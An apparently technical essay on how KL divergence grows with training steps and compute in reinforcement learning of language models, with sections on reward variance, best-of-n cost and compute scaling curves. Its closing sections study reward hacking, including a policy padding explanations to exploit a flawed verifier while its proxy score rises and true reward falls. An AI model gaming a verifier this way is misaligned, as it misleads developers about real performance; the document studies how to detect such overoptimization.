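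The comparison between the two policies suggests that KL is a better axis than training steps. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, so the larger policy must have reached its peak at a later step.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether KL grows linearly or quadratically with training steps. Suppose KL is 0.2 nats after 100 steps, and gold reward peaks at 20.1 nats, as in the earlier illustration. The run reaches that peak after about 1,000 steps if growth is quadratic, or about 10,000 if it is linear.

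### Why steady drift gives a quadratic

A small change Δ in the parameters changes the log probability of an output by about Δ · ∇log π. This is also the output's relative change in probability, and KL is about half the average square of that change. Therefore

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the *Fisher matrix*, is the average of ∇log π times its own transpose. Zhang and Ba use the same approximation. If every step moves the parameters by the same vector u, then Δ = t · u after t steps, and

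KL ≈ ½ · t² · uᵀ F u

Doubling the number of steps multiplies KL by four.

Now suppose the steps point in independent random directions. The inner products of different steps average to zero, so only their squared lengths add up. KL then grows in proportion to the number of steps, t.

Real updates combine a steady part with a random part. Let v be the length of the steady part and s the typical length of the random part, both measured with F so that a step of length 1 has a KL of 0.5 nats. Then

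KL ≈ ½ · (v² t² + s² t)

The table uses v = 0.01 and s = 0.1, so the random part of each step is ten times as long as the steady part.

| Steps | KL from drift | KL from noise | Total KL | Effect of doubling the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 2.2 times the KL |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 times |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 3.8 times |

Drift eventually dominates, even though noise is larger than drift at every step. A developer can check which case applies by plotting KL against training steps on log-log axes. A slope near 2 indicates drift, and a slope near 1 indicates a random walk.

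### Where the quadratic should break down

The approximation requires small changes. For some policies the quadratic holds much further, as a simple case shows. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* studies a *bandit*, a problem in which the policy picks one of a few actions and immediately gets a reward. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes training as a drift plus random diffusion. With a natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for the Fisher matrix, the main drift term changes an action's probability by

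η · π(action) · (its reward − the average reward)

where η is the learning rate. The log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities therefore changes by the same amount at every step. After t steps without noise, the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(ηt · r), which is the optimum of the penalized objective with β = 1/(ηt).

If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the KL is σ²η²t²/2, so it keeps growing quadratically with t. With a pass-or-fail reward, the KL can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the initial pass rate, so it eventually levels off. The next table shows a choice that starts at 50/50 as training raises its log odds by 0.5 every 100 steps.

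| Steps | Probability of the favored answer | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 0.030 |
| 200 | 73% | 0.111 |
| 400 | 88% | 0.328 |
| 800 | 98% | 0.603 |
| 1,600 | 99.97% | 0.690 |

KL nearly quadruples from step 100 to step 200 but hardly changes after step 800. A long output contains many such choices, so total KL can keep growing while some of them are still changing. It should grow more slowly than quadratically once most of them have stopped changing.

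A KL penalty also stops the growth, because its pull toward the reference increases with distance. For a single direction in parameter space, the approximation above gives

KL = K_max · (1 − exp(−t/τ))²

KL at first follows the same quadratic as without a penalty. It reaches 40% of its final level, K_max, at t = τ and 90% at 3τ. Zhang and Ba derive the final level for all directions together. With a fixed reference policy, halving β quadruples K_max and doubles the time τ needed to approach it. This matches the levelling off under strong penalties. It also means that the early part of a run is little guide to where KL will level off under a weak penalty.

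### Evidence from longer runs

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best support for steady drift. They fitted straight lines over training with a verifier to each of a model's weights and to the log probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts. In one run, R² values clustered near 0.8 for both. The typical R² stayed above 0.7 in all 13 settings, which covered several algorithms and models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

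A straight line fitted to a random walk has an average R² of about 0.44, so values near 0.8 are evidence of drift, though they are still compatible with a lot of random movement. When the researchers instead trained the same starting model to imitate example texts, R² was only around 0.4.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to noise in the rewards. A reward for the final answer credits every token, whether or not it helped. Over many steps, most of the resulting changes cancel out, leaving the pattern that successful outputs share. In support of this, adding noise to the imitation training raised the median R² from 0.43 to about 0.58.

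To test whether the drift continues, they also extended the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 without further training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving up to the point corresponding to about step 900, then fell. That point is three times as far from the initial weights as step 300, so KL there would be roughly nine times as high. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that the dominant part of the weight change evolves linearly through training.

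These results make quadratic growth in KL plausible for hundreds of steps, but they concern weights and token probabilities rather than KL itself. KL curves from longer runs are harder to interpret. *Scaling Up RL* plots KL across all eight stages of an NVIDIA run, but the run had a KL penalty, and the team reset the reference policy between stages, sometimes in response to spikes in KL. The curve therefore can't test whether KL grows quadratically. Lambert shows an OLMo run with no KL penalty in which KL rose and then fluctuated, so a quadratic doesn't fit the whole run.

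For now, the quadratic is a reasonable guess for the early and middle parts of an unpenalized run. Extending it to thousands of steps without new measurements would be risky.

### What changes the rate

Doubling the learning rate doubles the steady and random parts of each step, so KL at a given step is four times as high. Halving the learning rate and training for twice as long leaves the KL from the steady part unchanged but halves the KL from the random part.

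A learning rate that works in one setup can be too low in another. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained looped language models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, KL was only about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same learning rate on 12- and 14-billion-parameter models, whose mathematics scores improved substantially within 200 steps.

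KL also depends on the size of the gradient. In a successful run in *Closing the Loop*, the gradient norm was about 0.6 and KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on harder mathematics problems, the norm was about 0.1 and KL reached only 0.003. With plain gradient descent, a gradient six times smaller would reduce KL by a factor of 36 over the same number of steps. The actual factor was 28, but the runs used different tasks and the close match may be a coincidence.

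Most language model training uses the Adam optimizer, which divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so multiplying the loss by a constant makes no difference, as Gao and colleagues note. If the useful signal weakens but the noise doesn't, Adam's steps stay about the same length and become more random. KL then keeps growing, but its growth is closer to linear.

Larger batches average out more of the gradient noise. This reduces KL at a given step with plain gradient descent, but can increase it with Adam because more of each step goes in a consistent direction.

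Clipping slows drift but doesn't prevent it, because the limit moves with the policy. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token's log probability can rise by about 0.18 per batch, so its log ratio can grow linearly with the number of batches.

The KL that a run reaches also depends on the starting model. *ProFit* (2026) compared reinforcement learning from a base model with runs that began after supervised fine-tuning. The logged KL reached about 0.17 when training started from the base model but stayed below 0.05 when it started from a fine-tuned model. The paper describes the lower KL as a sign of stability, but one of the fine-tuned models went from about 1,400 tokens per output to over 8,000. If the log shows KL per token, a value of 0.05 would be 400 nats over an 8,000-token output.

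### Reward variance and saturation

A policy can learn slowly even when the reward is accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this using *reward variance*, which measures how much the proxy reward differs among the outputs a policy is likely to produce. If all likely outputs get nearly the same score, the gradient is close to zero even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

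They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(initial reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof shows that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, which prevents a small gradient from growing quickly once training starts. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Razin and colleagues report experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, in which training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward.

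In the Gaussian case above, the effect is larger than the minimum. After t steps, d is proportional to σ and the reward gain is σ²ηt, so halving the spread of the rewards halves d and cuts the gain to a quarter. GRPO removes much of this dependence by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, but that doesn't help when all the rewards in a group are the same.

With a pass-or-fail verifier, groups in which every output gets the same reward become common as the policy improves. If a policy passes 50% of the time, almost every group of 16 outputs contains both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 99%, only 15% of groups do. The share is the same at a pass rate of 1%, so problems that are far too hard also contribute little.

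### From steps to compute

The compute used by a run is a sum over its steps:

compute = Σ (outputs per step) × (tokens per output) × (cost per token)

A common approximation is that generating a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per model parameter and training on it takes another 6. Running the token through the initial policy to log KL adds 2 more, which increases the total by 25%.

This example uses a 14-billion-parameter model and the same batch as Cheng and colleagues, 512 prompts with 16 outputs each, or 8,192 outputs per step. It assumes that KL grows quadratically from 0.2 nats at step 100, and that outputs either stay at 2,000 tokens or grow steadily from 2,000 to 10,000 over 1,000 steps. The table gives compute in units of 10²¹ operations, excluding the compute used to log KL.

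| Steps | KL (nats) | Compute with constant length | Compute with growing length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

When length is constant, doubling the compute quadruples the KL, for example from 5 to 20 nats. The same increase takes three times the compute when length grows. A developer who assumed that KL always grows with the square of compute would have predicted 45 nats from tripling the compute. If length were proportional to the number of steps, compute would also grow with the square of the number of steps, so KL would be proportional to compute.

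Longer outputs can also raise total KL directly, which this example leaves out. The number of outputs sampled per step can also change. For example, DAPO replaces prompts that the policy always or never solves, and at a 99% pass rate it would have to sample almost seven groups to get one it could use.

Developers often measure compute in GPU-hours, so the conversion also depends on how efficient the hardware and software are. When Cheng and colleagues extended their runs from 200 to 350 steps, steps rose by 75% but cumulative GPU-hours nearly doubled, so the later steps took more GPU-hours on average.

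### The cost of KL in best-of-n

For best-of-n, the usual formula gives a KL of about log n − 1 when n is large, so reaching K nats takes about exp(K + 1) samples per prompt. That is about 60,000 samples for 10 nats and 1.3 billion for 20. Doubling the number of samples adds only 0.7 nats, whereas doubling the steps of a drifting reinforcement learning run quadruples its KL.

With the model from the example and 2,000 tokens per output, best-of-n at 20 nats would take 7 × 10²² operations for a single prompt. That is 40 times as many operations as the whole training run with constant length, which changes the policy for every prompt. This is why experiments with best-of-n stop at around 10 nats, while reinforcement learning can easily reach hundreds.

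Reinforcement learning uses much more KL for a given gain, so the comparison does not mean that it gets the same improvement with less compute.

### What compute curves predict

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, leave KL out and predict performance from compute. Across experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems with

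R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is compute, R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, a run has made 20% of its gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training run, then extended the run to 100,000. The model's pass rate closely followed the prediction. The run took 7,400 steps in total and used no KL penalty. From three repeats of a smaller run, they estimated the error in the fitted ceiling at about 0.02.

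Each training recipe needs its own curve. Using 32-bit precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches and a longer output limit (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as how the loss is averaged, mainly changed the speed of progress. Making better use of idle GPUs also improved the curve, but only because it saved compute, since each output was no more informative.

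The evidence is weaker for problems unlike those in training. Cheng and colleagues fitted this sigmoid and a straight line in log C to the first 200 steps of two runs, then checked both against the next 150 steps. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. The two formulas were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

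Both formulas give curves that only rise, so neither can describe overoptimization. The pass rate that Khatri and colleagues predict is a proxy reward on new prompts, so it would keep rising if the policy learned to exploit the verifier. They also saw runs with small batches stagnate on other benchmarks while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept improving. A compute curve can therefore predict the held-out pass rate accurately without predicting whether the model is improving on other benchmarks.

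### Steps, compute and proxy reward as axes

Training software records steps and compute reliably, which is a big advantage over KL. They also never decrease, so a plot of gold reward against them can't double back. Within a single recipe, they are often the easiest way to decide when to stop training.

Training steps are much less useful for comparing recipes. One step in the mathematics experiments of Cheng and colleagues used 8,192 outputs, compared with 768 in the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues. Some software counts each batch of outputs as a step, while other software counts each parameter update, and one batch may produce several updates. Many steps can also have little effect, as in the looped models that hardly changed in 421 steps.

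Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward, which training maximizes, as another measure of optimization. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when measured by proxy reward than by KL. But proxy reward would have separated the runs with different KL penalties, which followed a single curve when plotted against KL.

Proxy reward also depends on the scale of each reward model. With a pass-or-fail verifier, it can't exceed 1, and it stops being informative once nearly all outputs pass. The policy may keep changing after that because of the few remaining failures or random updates.

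Any of these axes can still be a poor measure of the harm done by optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy's values are always wrong, but it ranks outputs correctly, so optimizing it does no damage however far the policy moves from its starting point. Wahi recommends reporting the proxy and the true reward separately, along with how much the gap between them has grown since the start of training.

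### Tracking the gap directly

Tracking that gap requires knowing the true reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a computer can calculate it exactly. The model has to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can find every minimal combination of facts that determines the decision. The true reward depends on how well the facts the model cites match those combinations.

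They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several flawed verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every output. One flawed verifier checked whether the cited facts were sufficient to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations. Its proxy reward ended at 0.94 on held-out rules, while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward with the same random seed raised the true reward to 0.838.

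The padding would have been easy to miss because the explanations did not get longer. One late explanation cited eight facts when three determined the decision, but the word count did not increase. Proxy reward was not a useful axis either, because it was close to its maximum while the true reward was falling.

Another verifier checked only whether the model gave the right decision. Nearly every output passed almost from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. True reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value. But in one run of a second implementation, the same verifier left true reward 0.094 below that of the exact-reward run, and the proxy reward did not reveal the shortfall because it remained saturated. Counting steps would have overstated the amount of training in both cases.

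Arunkumar and colleagues found that damage in their main experiment was roughly proportional to the share of steps with a learning signal multiplied by how often the verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. They could measure the second quantity before training. Verifiers that scored explanations too generously did more damage than ones that scored them too harshly.

The effect was much smaller in the second implementation. The verifier that ignored padding lowered true reward by 0.218 in the main experiment, averaged over two seeds, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later runs. A forecast based on the first set of coefficients would have greatly overestimated the loss.

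Most tasks have no exact verifier, but a developer can still score some outputs from each checkpoint using people or a more careful automatic check. In this experiment, 96 held-out explanations gave a standard error of about 0.02, which is small enough to detect a fall of 0.06. Scoring a sample also takes much less work than scoring every output.
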